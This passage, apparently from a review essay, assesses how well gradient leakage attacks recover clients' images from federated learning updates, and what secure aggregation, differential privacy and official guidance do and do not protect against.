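The one-hidden-layer network reached only 51 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86 per cent for ResNet-18, and Zhu, Huang and Xie argue that few developers would choose it for images. They also tested *Robbing the Fed*, an active attack that inserts extra layers at the front of the network. It recovered clear images even after five local passes, but a ResNet-18 with these layers failed to learn, which a client could notice without inspecting the layers.

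Some of the failures come from how the researchers ran the attacks. Zhu, Huang and Xie ran the original 2019 gradient-matching attack with ten guessed images against an update computed on about 500, which ten images are very unlikely to reproduce. They also took each attack's settings from its original paper instead of tuning them for FedAvg, and they judged the results from sample pictures without scores.

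Baglin and colleagues ran every attack for only 50 iterations, whereas Guo and colleagues ran the cosine attack for 24,000. In Baglin and colleagues' benchmark, the cosine attack reached a PSNR of 5.8 on CIFAR-10, which is weak evidence against an attack that normally needs thousands of iterations. GradInversion reached 20.2 in the same test and tended to improve as training went on. But the attacked network reached a final accuracy of only 42 per cent, so this is little evidence of how attacks would perform on a well-trained network.

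The benchmark also covers an attack that a hospital should worry about more than a phone user. The method from *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* searches for one batch that matches the gradients from several rounds together, by minimising

$$\sum_t \mathrm{dist}\big(\nabla \ell(\hat x; w_t),\, g_t\big),$$

where $\hat x$ is the guessed batch, $w_t$ are the weights in round $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient the client sent then. Each round adds more equations about the same pixels. Averaged over the whole of training, its LPIPS was 0.195, compared with 0.228 for GradInversion. The method needs the client to use the same batch repeatedly, so Baglin and colleagues arranged that for every attack. On ImageNet it needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their graphics card.

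Attacks that use a generator depend less on the gradient, and sometimes not at all. Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise and ran GGL, which searches a pretrained generator's latent codes. Given the right label, GGL still produced images like those it produces from real gradients. *Learning to Invert* (2022) instead trains a network to turn gradients directly into images. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this method worked equally well on trained and untrained targets, but it needs a collection of images similar to the client's. They judge that most servers won't have one, which seems right for rare medical scans but too optimistic for faces, since large collections of faces are public.

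Du and colleagues found that attacks worked well only on images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels and batches of fewer than 30. They prove that when a batch contains more pixel values than the network has weights, some different batch gives the same gradient. ResNet-18, with about 11.7 million weights, reaches this limit at 78 photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Attacks fail at much smaller batches, so the limit can't be the main reason, and the theorem also doesn't account for an attacker's preference for natural-looking images. Their examples of lost detail are more informative, with attacks recovering the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and the background of a sign but not its text. Losing such details would barely change a score for the whole image, although the text may be the private part.

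Fan and colleagues argue that poor reconstructions can come from a weak search. An earlier attack on a three-hidden-layer network returned noisy images with a gradient distance of only 0.15 to 0.2, and other researchers concluded that many wrong images share the client's gradient. Fan and colleagues reply that this distance looks small only because it comes from tiny differences spread over a great many entries, so the noisy image doesn't solve the matching problem and a better search would get closer. Their attack, FedLeak, therefore matches only a selected part of the gradient and penalises the guess's gradient. The server is passive and knows the learning rate and batch size.

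This undermines the broadest reading of the negative studies, because the failure of older attacks doesn't show that a new one will fail. It is weaker evidence about FedAvg, because Fan and colleagues' analysis assumes that the server has an exact estimate of the gradient and correct labels, and both assumptions become doubtful after hundreds of local steps. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) also reports tests in realistic federated settings. Its attack uses a generative model to steer the search towards natural images. Even with both results, it is still necessary to know how many images a client used and how many steps it took.

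Guo and colleagues defined analytic attacks as requiring a malicious server, which makes them easy to detect. The passive peeling attack of 2026 overturns that part of the verdicts, because a client that inspected the model would find nothing wrong. Peeling needs a fully connected first layer, which is unusual in models for photographs but normal in models for tables of blood results or income records.

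Local steps don't necessarily stop the division that attack uses. Suppose a first-layer neuron fires for only one image, (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), in two successive local steps, with error signals −0.3 and −0.1. The summed weight gradient is (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20) and the summed bias gradient is −0.4. Dividing the first by the second still gives the image. The later stage of peeling, which subtracts known images' contributions from other neurons' gradients, is harder because it needs the weights at every step. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's recoveries from FedSGD therefore don't show whether the attack works against FedAvg.

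### What secure aggregation hides

The studies above mostly assume that the server can read each client's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by having clients add random masks that cancel in the total. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the values 2, 5 and 1, and the secrets are 40 for the first and second clients, 17 for the first and third, and 9 for the second and third. They send 2 + 40 + 17 = 59, 5 − 40 + 9 = −26 and 1 − 17 − 9 = −25. The server learns only that the total is 8. Real protocols use very large random numbers and can handle phones that drop out.

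The summed gradient still contains information about every client's images. Huang and colleagues point out that a passive server can attack it, and *Learning to Invert* describes such attacks as still effective. Their effectiveness depends on the number of clients. Ten hospitals that each send a gradient from eight scans produce the equivalent of a batch of 80, which is beyond the range where Du and colleagues found that search works well, and 1,000 phones produce a far larger batch. An attacker who does recover an image from the sum doesn't automatically know whose it is.

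An active server can get around secure aggregation. In an attack described by Guo and colleagues, the server sends different weights to different clients so that the sum reveals one target's update. In another attack, LOKI, the server gives each client its own filters, which let it separate the clients' contributions after aggregation. Secure aggregation therefore works best when clients can check that they all received the same ordinary model.

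### Phone keyboards and hospitals

Google trains language models for Gboard, its phone keyboard, by federated learning. It reported in 2023 that it had launched more than twenty of these models with differential privacy, and that two of them also used secure aggregation. To provide differential privacy, Gboard's server adds noise after combining the phones' updates. The noise limits what someone can learn from the finished model, but without secure aggregation the server can still see each phone's update.

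Google's published guarantees correspond to privacy budgets of roughly 3 to 12 for everything one phone contributes, with $\delta = 0.00001$. By the earlier formula, an attacker with 10,000 equally likely candidates would have at most about a 0.25 per cent chance of picking the right one at the lower end of that range. At the upper end, the formula sets no useful limit. Gboard's data are typed words, so the experiments on images can't measure its risk directly.

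A group of hospitals is closer to the laboratory setting, with few clients, images as data, and the same participants in every round. If all but one of the hospitals share their updates with the server, secure aggregation no longer protects the remaining one. But Hatamizadeh and colleagues expect hospitals to hold many images and take many local steps, and they consider such clients low-risk. They recommend homomorphic encryption, which lets the server combine updates without decrypting them. Their attack failed when the attacker didn't have the current weights, and they found that hiding only the most important layers could be enough.

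### Official positions and known incidents

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, warns in *TechDispatch* against treating exchanged updates as anonymous. Under EU law, data about people that aren't anonymous remain personal data, so keeping the photographs on the device doesn't by itself free an organisation from its legal duties. NIST and its British partner also treat reconstruction from updates as a reason for further protection. Their posts on federated learning cover encryption and secure aggregation to protect the updates, and differential privacy to protect the trained model.

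There is no well-documented public case of someone using a gradient leakage attack to steal data from a deployed federated system. This is weak evidence of safety, because clients can't detect a passive attack and an operator that carried one out would have little reason to announce it. The lack of cases does suggest that criminals don't commonly use these attacks to steal images. They may have easier options, such as copying the original files from a phone or a hospital network.
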